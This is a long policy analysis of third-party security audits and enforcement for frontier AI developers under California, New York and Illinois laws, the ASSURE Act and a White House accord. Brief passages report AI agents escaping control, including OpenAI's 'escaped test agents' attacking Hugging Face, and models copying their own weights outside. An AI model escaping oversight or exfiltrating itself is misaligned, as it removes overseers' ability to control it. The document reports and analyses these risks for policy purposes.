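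A new Frontier Model Division, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models, would have run the accreditation. It would also have reviewed developers' annual statements, advised the attorney general on possible violations and charged fees to cover its costs. This would have given California a small regulator specializing in frontier AI.

By 22 August the California Legislature had replaced this arrangement with the annual audit starting in 2026. The amended bill kept the board but dropped the division, and gave the division's rule-making to the Government Operations Agency. The first audit would now happen two years earlier, but it was no longer a condition for releasing a model. A company with a damning report could have continued selling access to its model while the attorney general decided whether to sue.

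The wording of the developer's duty also changed. The protocol described in June had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill's term for mass casualties and comparable disasters. The final text requires "reasonable care" to avoid producing one. This shifted the focus from the result to the developer's conduct, so an auditor could have assessed whether the company had tried hard enough instead of having to assess how confident anyone could be that the model was safe enough.

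### What the auditor would have had to decide

An auditor would have had to decide what "reasonable" meant before reporting whether a developer complied, and two auditors could reach opposite conclusions and each claim to have done the job. For example, a developer's protocol might require two employees to approve every transfer of weights and an outside firm to test the network each year. One auditor might check the approval logs, confirm that the test took place and report no problems. Another might find the same paperwork in order but report that the protections are not reasonable because a foreign intelligence service could bribe two employees.

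The bill gives some support to the first auditor. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them, which reads like an instruction to write something an auditor can check item by item. The developer also had to implement the protocol as written. The auditor's report did not have to include an overall opinion that the security was good enough. An auditor could have described the developer's steps, listed no violations and left readers to draw their own conclusions.

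The text as a whole supports the second auditor, though. The audit covered compliance with all of section 22603, which first requires developers to implement reasonable cybersecurity protections, a duty separate from having a protocol. The protocol itself had to specify protections that would amount to reasonable care if carried out, so even an auditor who looked only at the protocol had to judge whether it was adequate.

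SB 1047 would also have required the developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement of compliance for the attorney general. The statement would have had to assess the risk that following the protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent critical harm, so the legislators evidently understood that a company could follow its own rules and still be unsafe.

Many auditors would probably have drifted toward the first approach, because checking logs is familiar work and produces findings that are easy to defend. To call a client's security unreasonable, an auditor would have had to specify an attacker, which the bill did not do, estimate that attacker's abilities and argue with the client's own engineers. The agency's guidance could have made this easier by specifying the attacker, but it was not due until 2027.

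### The objections and the veto

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology industry groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered the main complaints by arguing that the bill was not onerous, did not license AI and would not burden startups with exorbitant costs.

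The committee had the stronger argument on cost. A $1 million audit would have added only 1 percent to the $100 million in computing costs that brought a model under the bill. The committee also noted that developers already claimed to do the kind of risk assessments the bill required. If so, the bill would mainly have added someone to check that they did.

In June, the bill barred a company from releasing its product without a certificate from a state-accredited examiner. That put the company in much the same position as one that needs a licence, even if a private firm signed the certificate. The committee's denial that the bill amounted to licensing would have been more convincing in August, after legislators had largely answered this objection by turning the certificate into an annual report.

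Newsom vetoed the bill. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he said that it would apply stringent standards based on a model's size, without adequately considering whether companies deployed the system in high-risk settings. He objected to which models the bill covered, and that objection would have applied equally to a version without audits.

The objection is also weaker for theft than for most other risks. Where a developer deploys its model greatly affects the risk of a bad medical or lending decision, but a thief chooses where to use a stolen model. If a company uses a powerful model only to draft emails, someone who steals the weights can still use it to plan cyberattacks, so the security a model needs depends mainly on what it can do.

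### Audit clauses after the veto

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, then expanded SB 53 to follow the group's report. His office described the report's approach as "trust, but verify" in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

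SB 53 still contained an audit clause that summer, but lawmakers removed it before the final vote in September. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. The remaining provision requires a large developer to disclose how it approaches the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its measures against them. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) acknowledges in its opening findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but it does not require anyone independent to check that they do.

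New York's legislators likewise removed an annual audit from an early version of the RAISE Act.

The Illinois General Assembly borrowed the basic design of SB 1047 for the audits that the state will require from 2028. The developer hires the auditor every year, the auditor can see unredacted materials, and the lead auditor signs the report. Illinois is stricter in several respects. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must explain the methods used, disclose any conflicts of interest and state whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

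But the Illinois act gives the state less information than SB 1047 would have given California. Even when the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency request the report, they receive it "with redactions", and the developer may redact material to protect its own cybersecurity. If an auditor concludes that a particular weakness leaves the weights exposed, the developer may lawfully black out that passage before any official sees it. The act's public records exemptions do mention unredacted reports in officials' possession, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through a legal demand during an investigation.

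The developer may also make the auditor read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits are sensible, since an auditor's laptop full of network diagrams would attract thieves, but they also make the auditor's work harder to recheck later.

A developer that skips the audit in Illinois risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, even if no one shows harm. The act sets no penalty for auditors. It also assigns no state body to write audit standards, which leaves them to the profession. If the federal government adopts substantially equivalent rules that include audits, the state can let developers comply with those instead.

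California has started to regulate auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire any. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. The first sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organizations. According to Xinhua, the second gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to set up a register of AI auditors, and after that date auditors must be registered to carry out the audits the bill covers. A news article posted on the California State Senate's *In The News* page describes the bills as infrastructure for a voluntary system, which is more accurate than the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, which could give the impression that audits are now compulsory.

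Reactions to these two laws differed from the reaction to SB 1047. OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would set up its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. That worry is reasonable for a company that operates in many states, but standards for securing model weights may take years to develop, and somebody has to judge developers' security in the meantime.

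| Law or bill | Outside check on the developer | Who chooses the evaluator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 version | Certificate of compliance before use or release, from 2028 | Developer, from auditors accredited by the state | Replaced by August 2024 |
| SB 1047, final version | Annual audit from 2026 | Developer | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | None required | None | In force |
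| RAISE Act (New York) | None required | None | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | Annual audit from 2028 | Developer, with limits on financial ties | Enacted |
| ASSURE Act (California) | Evaluators embedded in large developers | State | Introduced in December 2026 |

### The ASSURE Act

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee added the audit requirement to SB 1047 in 2024, introduced a new bill, AB 1, on 7 December 2026. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) presents the bill as a way to strengthen SB 53. It argues that the public knows about recent incidents in which developers lost control of their models largely because companies chose to report them, and that it is unclear whether SB 53 required those reports.

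Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, called the proposed evaluators auditors, but their role would differ a good deal from an auditor's under SB 1047. The state would assign them, so a developer could not choose a lenient one. They would also work inside the company all year and might notice when engineers bypass the approval process to meet a deadline, whereas an annual auditor mostly sees what the developer has prepared for the visit.

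The bill would apply its strictest duties to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. SB 53's revenue threshold, by contrast, leaves out a well-funded developer that has not yet sold much. Spending is the better measure for security because a stolen model is just as dangerous if its developer has no customers.

AB 1 would also let California's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or disclose information about one. Such an order could come much faster than action under SB 1047, where an unfavorable audit would have had no direct consequence until the attorney general went to court. But the orders are for incidents, so an evaluator's finding that the weights were poorly protected might not be grounds for one if nobody had yet tried to steal them.

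Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says the bill adds substantive requirements to SB 53's disclosures and would require companies to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. The published summary specifies no level of security for model weights. Unless legislators add one, an evaluator who finds ordinary corporate security around a frontier model will have to judge whether it is adequate, as SB 1047's auditors would have, using mainly the developer's own framework.

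## Whether outside auditors can judge a frontier developer's security

Illinois will require annual audits of frontier developers from 2028, and six AI companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Outsiders can rely on such an audit only if the auditor knows how a capable thief works, sees enough of the company to look for weaknesses, and can report them without fear of losing the client.

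### What ordinary security audits examine

Many technology companies already pay for security audits, usually of two kinds. One is the SOC 2 examination, which follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The company describes its system and the controls it has chosen, and an accounting firm gives an opinion on them. In the fuller version, Type 2, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over several months. For example, the auditor might pick 25 employees who left that year and check that the company closed their accounts promptly.

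An ISO 27001 audit mainly examines how a company manages security, such as whether it assigns responsibility for security risks and reviews its own work. The certificate lasts three years, with smaller audits in between.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic holds an ISO 27001 certificate and that OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security controls. But passing such an audit does not show that a developer could stop a state-backed thief, partly because the developer chooses which systems the audit covers. A SOC 2 report on a chatbot service can leave out the machines used to train the next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that a developer may protect its public service well but leave its training systems or weight storage exposed. It also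 notes that at least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen.

These auditors also check whether a control works as the company described it, not whether someone could get around it. A foreign intelligence service might exploit an unknown flaw in the software that enforces the control, bribe an engineer who has legitimate access, or tamper with a server before delivery. Finding that 25 accounts were closed promptly is no evidence that the company could stop any of these attacks.

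Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their networks, come closer to testing whether a developer could resist a real attack. But a typical commercial test involves a few people for a few weeks, which puts it between the attacks RAND associates with SL2 and SL3. A developer that withstands such a test therefore learns little about whether its security meets SL4.

### Who could test for more

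Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of firm that could review whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and rated each kind on five criteria.

| Type of firm | Knowledge of frontier AI | Experience of compliance reviews | Ability to handle sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms, such as METR | High | Low | Medium |
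| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

No type of auditor does well on everything, so Homewood and colleagues suggest combinations, such as a Big Four firm working with specialists. For weight theft, the specialists should probably come from security firms. Much of the work concerns networks, buildings and staff, so weak knowledge of AI matters less than it would in testing whether a model can help make a weapon. It still matters because an auditor who doesn't know how researchers use weights cannot easily distinguish the access they need from the access they merely find convenient.

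Law firms have an unusual advantage because attorney-client privilege may keep their findings confidential. Confidentiality might encourage a company to look harder for its own weaknesses, but it could also keep the results from an attorney general.

Few of the people who evaluate the safety of frontier AI specialize in how well companies guard model weights. Most study what models can do. Brundage and colleagues estimated that non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred full-time safety evaluators. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute was much larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In December 2025, eight organizations founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which coordinates standards.

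Conventional security auditors are far more numerous. Homewood and colleagues give NCC Group, IOActive and Mandiant as examples. But Brundage and colleagues found that outside checks on the protection of model weights are much less developed than SOC 2 audits, ISO certification and penetration testing. Mandiant belongs to Google, so Google could hardly call it an outside auditor, and Google's competitors might not want it to examine their defences.

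At SL4 and SL5, an auditor would probably need help from an intelligence service. A developer might reasonably hesitate to give a detailed list of its weaknesses to an agency whose work includes breaking into networks. Ten governments and institutions, including the United States, Britain and the European Commission, joined a network of AI safety institutes in 2024, but its joint exercises have tested AI systems rather than developers' security.

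### What an auditor can conclude from the evidence

Suppose a developer's framework promises that two employees must approve every transfer of weights. Homewood and colleagues divide the evidence an auditor could use into four tiers, and each would support a different conclusion about this promise:

- **Structural evidence**, such as policies and organization charts, shows that the rule exists and who is responsible for it.
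- **Procedural evidence**, such as approval emails and request tickets, shows that employees have used the rule at least some of the time.
- **Operational evidence**, such as interviews and watching people work, can reveal that engineers approve each other's requests without reading them.
- **Technical evidence**, such as system logs and the auditor's own tests, can show whether the machines block a transfer that nobody approved.

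An auditor who sees only policies and organization charts can report little beyond the company's good intentions. More revealing evidence costs more to collect and exposes more secrets. Employees may also withhold information because they fear retaliation or doubt that speaking up will change anything.

Even complete evidence does not help an auditor much if the developer's commitment is vague. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that it expected the "concrete measures implemented to reach each level of security to evolve substantially". An auditor cannot mark that as kept or broken. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning such commitments into a list of specific controls, so auditors can test a random selection and record a yes or no for each. This makes the audit more consistent, but it gives a great deal of influence to whoever writes the list, which would be the developer or a firm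 it hires.

All of this concerns compliance. Homewood and colleagues leave the adequacy of a framework to separate reviews.

### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes frontier AI auditing. He and his colleagues wanted audits to cover adequacy as well, by comparing a company's practices with regulations and the industry's best practice. Their paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

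| Level | Length and access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor may still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; tests of one system and some internal documents | There are no glaring problems in that system | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal security documents, incident records and interviews across several teams | Staff follow the policies in the areas examined, and basic controls work there | Problems in areas outside the sample; sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
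| AAL-3 | Several years; any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | The security protocols work as described, and most concealment would have come to light | Very sophisticated deception; flaws unknown to the whole industry | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; unannounced inspections, tests of hardware and several independent teams | The conclusion holds even if the company tries hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

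In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, if people invested in the methods soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies.

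Assurance levels (AALs) measure how likely an auditor's conclusion is to be true, while RAND's security levels (SLs) measure which attackers a developer can withstand. The conclusion of an AAL-4 audit is very likely to be true, but it might be that the company has only SL2 security. Anyone who reads that a developer "passed an AAL-3 audit" still needs to know which attackers the auditor considered.

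AAL-2 also seems less suited to theft than to many other risks, because the auditor assumes that the areas examined are typical of the rest. That assumption is reasonable for a problem spread across a company, such as careless record-keeping, but less so when a thief is looking for the one system that is less protected than the rest. Suppose 200 machines can reach the weights and one is badly protected. An auditor who picks 40 at random has a 20 percent chance of including it. The auditor can improve those odds by first checking the machines a thief would try, but this requires an attacker's knowledge, which ordinary auditors lack. For weight security, the most valuable feature of AAL-3 may be the auditor's authority to look anywhere.

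Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks, and that someone could carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. They want developers to tell auditors about major changes, and certificates to lapse when the facts behind them change. Under a yearly audit like the one in Illinois, a company could reorganize its data centres and not be audited again for months.

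Giving auditors more access also makes them a target for attackers. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping documents on site, as Illinois allows, limiting what each reviewer sees, and recording which files they open. But an AAL-3 auditor would know so much that its own security would have to be nearly as strong as the developer's, which may be hard for a non-profit with 20 employees.

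### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

An auditor with enough skill and access may still have reasons not to report a problem. The best evidence on this comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

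Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed relevant degrees, the regulator recertified them every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while measuring pollution properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

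The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat rate of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings at these plants. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

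The researchers also had the colleges recheck some of the ordinary plants, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the limit for particulate air pollution, but 59 percent of the colleges' readings were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

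The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and the difference in reported pollution remained when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two arrangements. This suggests that the reforms changed how auditors behaved and did not simply attract more honest ones. Plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

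Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, they could not isolate the effect of each. They argued that the reforms depend on one another. If auditors receive a good flat fee but nobody rechecks their work, a plant can still bribe them. If someone rechecks their work but plants still choose them, auditors can still win business through a reputation for leniency. Penalties probably mattered as well, since the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of the plants in the year before the experiment.

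### A market with six clients

Frontier auditors face a conflict of interest similar to the one Duflo and colleagues studied, though Duflo and colleagues cautioned that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators get most of their money from philanthropy and developers, and depend on the developers' goodwill for access to the next model. An evaluator who publishes an embarrassing finding may not get that access.

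Central payment would be the easiest reform to copy. A state or an industry body could collect a levy from each developer and pay the auditors itself, however few companies there are. Random assignment would be harder because only a handful of firms may be able to judge a frontier developer, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If four auditors served six developers, each would soon have worked for most of them. Auditors might also hope for a job at a company they audit, and Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier AI experts already own shares in a developer. They recommend that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company they audit, and that experts who have recently left a developer take only narrow technical roles.

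Rechecking would have to be much more frequent. Repeating 20 percent of six annual audits means repeating about one a year, so each developer would be rechecked roughly once every five years. Repeating all six would be better, and at $1 million per AAL-2 audit it would cost around $6 million a year, which is little for companies of this size.

The larger obstacle is that nobody has an instrument that measures whether a network would keep out a foreign intelligence service, and two honest teams could disagree about it. The colleges that rechecked auditors' pollution readings in Gujarat could measure the same pollutants with the same technology, usually within a couple of weeks. A second security team could still check whether the first team's logs were complete or whether an old account still works. But if auditors' pay depended on such rechecks, they would have a reason to concentrate on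 things like old accounts and neglect the risk that an engineer could be bribed.

Dishonesty in frontier audits may also differ from that in Gujarat, where auditors apparently made up numbers. A frontier auditor who wants to please a client can write a truthful report about the wrong systems. To prevent that, whoever assigns the auditor would also have to decide what the audit covers.

The Gujarat experiment gives good reason to stop developers from choosing and paying their auditors, but it does not show how to recognize a good security audit. California's proposed ASSURE Act, under which the state would assign evaluators, comes closest to the Gujarat reforms.

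### The White House accord

American companies are about to try a much looser arrangement. In September 2026 Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

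The accord gave no dates. The administration's AI task force set deadlines in early December, after its officials met the six companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. It then has until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for those controls and put them into effect. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

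The companies will thus hire auditors at least a month before they need standards to be audited against. An auditor who signs a contract in December has to agree on the scope and price without knowing what the standards will contain. This timing could be innocent, since finding an auditor takes time and an experienced one could help a company write better standards. But an auditor who helps write the standards in January will later judge its own work. Each company also sets its own internal standards.

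The dated commitments also don't mention model weights. A company could apparently meet them with an audit of the filters that stop its chatbot from giving dangerous advice, and leave an audit of its protections against weight theft to a later year.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord does not define who is qualified to perform the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. Desai also warned that customers might mistake a favourable report on a few safeguards for an endorsement of the whole system. Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so strict requirements for auditors would probably bring the firm business. The objection is still sound, because a company that wanted an easy audit could exploit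 any of these gaps.

Desai welcomed a new product from the AICPA and AIUC, a company that develops standards for insuring AI. The product combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Testing every quarter is better than an annual visit, but these tests concern how agents behave, so an agent could pass them even while someone was copying the underlying model's weights.

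The accord's greatest advantage is speed, since its auditors should start about a year before Illinois's audit duty begins. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said at the White House that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. The administration was also considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

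There is also a reasonable argument against fixing the standards first. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Rules written in a hurry might lock in poor methods, while a year of varied audits could show which methods find real problems. Outsiders would learn little from those audits, though, unless all six companies published enough to compare the results, rather than only announcing that they had been audited.

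### California's rules on who may audit

California already has rules on who may audit cybersecurity, though their purpose is to protect privacy. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, in force since January 2026, require yearly cybersecurity audits of businesses that handle large amounts of consumers' personal information. The largest businesses must complete their first reports by April 2028.

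The auditor must know both cybersecurity and how to audit it, and must follow professional standards such as those of the AICPA or the International Organization for Standardization. Auditors must not assess a security programme they helped to develop or run. They must not base their findings mainly on what managers tell them, which rules out the heavy reliance on company statements that Brundage and colleagues accept at AAL-1. These two requirements would make the White House accord considerably stronger.

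The privacy rules are weaker than the accord in one respect, because they let a company use its own employee as the auditor. The employee must report to an executive who is not responsible for cybersecurity, but the employee still works for the company whose failures the audit might reveal. The rules also protect personal information, so an auditor could examine a frontier developer's customer records thoroughly without having any duty to examine its model weights.

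SB 813, California's new law on AI verification organizations, sets criteria for organizations instead of individual auditors. The version state senator Jerry McNerney first proposed in 2025 would have had the attorney general approve these organizations, and would have given developers of the models they certified a defence in some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Such a defence would give developers equally strong reasons to seek certification and to look for the most lenient certifier. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

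State approval can keep out firms that don't know how to examine a data centre, but it does less to keep auditors independent of the companies they audit. The auditors in Gujarat were all state-certified, and the regulator could have revoked their certificates for false reporting, yet they kept reporting pollution just below the limit for the plants that paid them. SB 813's system is voluntary, so developers can choose whether to use an approved organization, and an organization that wants their business has a similar reason to be lenient.

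## What state attorneys general can enforce and find out under frontier AI laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been able to sue the largest frontier developers under SB 53 since January 2026. Unlike an auditor, he doesn't depend on them for fees or future business. But his office can sue under the act only over the failures the act lists, and it has no right to regular inspections that would reveal them.

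### What counts as a violation

The penalty clause in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, covers four failures by a large frontier developer:

- It does not publish or send the state a document that the act requires, or the document is not "compliant".
- It does not comply with its own frontier AI framework.
- It does not report a critical safety incident.
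- It makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, about how it manages that risk, or about whether it follows its framework.

The ban on misleading statements also covers statements made outside formal documents. If a chief executive tells a conference that no foreign government could steal the company's weights, but the company's own tests show otherwise, the attorney general may have a case even if the framework makes no such claim. There is an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. It covers only statements, so it does not protect a developer that breaks its framework because it honestly misread the wording.

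Frontier developers with revenues of $500 million or less must still publish basic facts about new models, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause mentions only large developers, so it is unclear what the attorney general could do under SB 53 if a smaller company lied about its security.

The penalty for a violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. Late changes to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Even the smallest company in the "large" category takes in $1 million in less than a day. The act doesn't explain how to count violations. A developer that leaves a promised control switched off for 200 days might have committed one violation or 200, so the maximum could be $1 million or $200 million. If the control costs $150 million a year,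 the developer would save money by leaving it off unless a court counted by the day.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and SB 53 does not provide for a court order requiring a developer to improve its security. To get one, the office has to use another law, such as the unfair competition law it used to sue OpenAI over escaped test agents. SB 53 allows this by stating that its duties add to those in other laws.

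### Keeping a weak promise

Most of these violations involve a mismatch between what a developer says and what it does. A developer may therefore be safe from enforcement if it promises little security for its weights, keeps that promise and doesn't exaggerate its security. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a non-profit AI watchdog, said, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

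There is a serious argument that SB 53 requires more. The state can penalize a document that isn't "compliant", and a framework that mitigates no catastrophic risk arguably doesn't meet the act's definition of a framework. Catastrophic risk includes risks from a developer's "storage" of a model, so badly protected weights can create it. The framework must also cover how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations", and courts must interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes.

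A developer has good answers to most of this. It must describe how it reviews adequacy, but it still does the review itself. In the opening findings, the legislature says that it intends to create more transparency and that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. This seems to distinguish what lawmakers required from what they hoped for. A court can interpret the law liberally to settle the meaning of an unclear word, but it would hesitate to restore SB 1047's duty of reasonable security that way.

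The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. In that incident, the model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. If a gang stole a model and closely directed its attacks on hospitals, the model's conduct might not meet any of these three conditions.

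The attorney general could probably use the stronger reading against a security section that is empty or close to it. A court is much less likely to use the word "compliant" to choose between SL3 and SL4. For any developer that has written a few serious pages about security, the attorney general mostly judges consistency rather than adequacy.

### How New York and Illinois differ

Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act and enforce certain provisions against large developers, while the attorney general enforces others. Davis Wright Tremaine described the department's powers to make and enforce rules as broad.

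The office probably can't use its rules to set a minimum level of security, but it might be able to require developers to describe their security better. For example, a regulation could require every framework to name the attackers its security is meant to stop. Developers would still choose their own level of security, but the attorney general would have a much clearer promise to enforce.

New York's amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Developers that don't file required disclosures owe $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

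Illinois's law copies New York's main penalties and also bans materially misleading statements, except those made in good faith, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state's attorney general will be able to request the redacted report of the yearly audit, a source that the other two states' attorneys general lack (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

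| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; $1,000 a day for unfiled disclosures | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office, each for certain duties | Attorney general |
| Power to write rules | Office of Emergency Services, mainly to accept federal incident reporting in place of the state's | New office, to implement the act | No body has the job of writing audit standards |
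| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |

None of the three laws lets a competitor, customer or advocacy group sue for these penalties. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California does not and lets certain employees sue over retaliation. If an attorney general decides a case is too difficult or expensive, there may be nobody else to bring it.

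### What developers publish

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticizes the law in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) for having "no systematic way to verify compliance". It expects enforcement to depend on media reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's own suspicions. The act does create several channels of information, but most reveal little about how well a developer protects its weights.

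The published framework is the easiest source to use. A large developer must review it every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The attorney general can learn from these documents what a developer promised and whether it has since weakened the promise, but not whether its engineers follow it in practice.

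Developers can redact these documents to protect their cybersecurity, so the most useful details may be missing. But they must keep the full text for five years. They must also describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of material they removed and why, so an investigator has some idea of what to ask for.

### Incident reports and confidential summaries

Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering them. Unauthorized access to model weights, or their removal, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copies a developer's best model and secretly runs it in its own country, the developer may not have to report the theft. The same is probably true if thieves use the model to steal $500 million without hurting anyone, because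 financial harm alone counts only above $1 billion.

Earlier drafts were much stricter. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, described California and New York bills that required companies to report any unauthorized access to weights to the attorney general. Lawmakers then limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. This limit can exclude harmless intrusions, which are some of the best evidence that security is weak and occur while there is still time to fix the problem. Companies have an understandable reason to want the limit, since a very broad rule might require a report whenever an employee opened a file without permission.

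The threshold excludes other serious failures. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that California said the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's escaped agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, did not meet the threshold.

Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) examined a draft of the act under which the attorney general would have set up the reporting system, reviewed the reports and had some power to update the law by regulation. Under the final act, the Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports instead. It may pass them to other state agencies, but the act does not expressly require it to send them to the attorney general.

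Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office could learn from these summaries that a developer worries about one of its models getting around its controls, perhaps by copying its own weights to an outside machine, but the summaries need not discuss theft by humans. Lawmakers originally wanted developers to publish these assessments, but the final act keeps the summaries confidential and limits access to staff who specifically need them.

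### Employees and subpoenas

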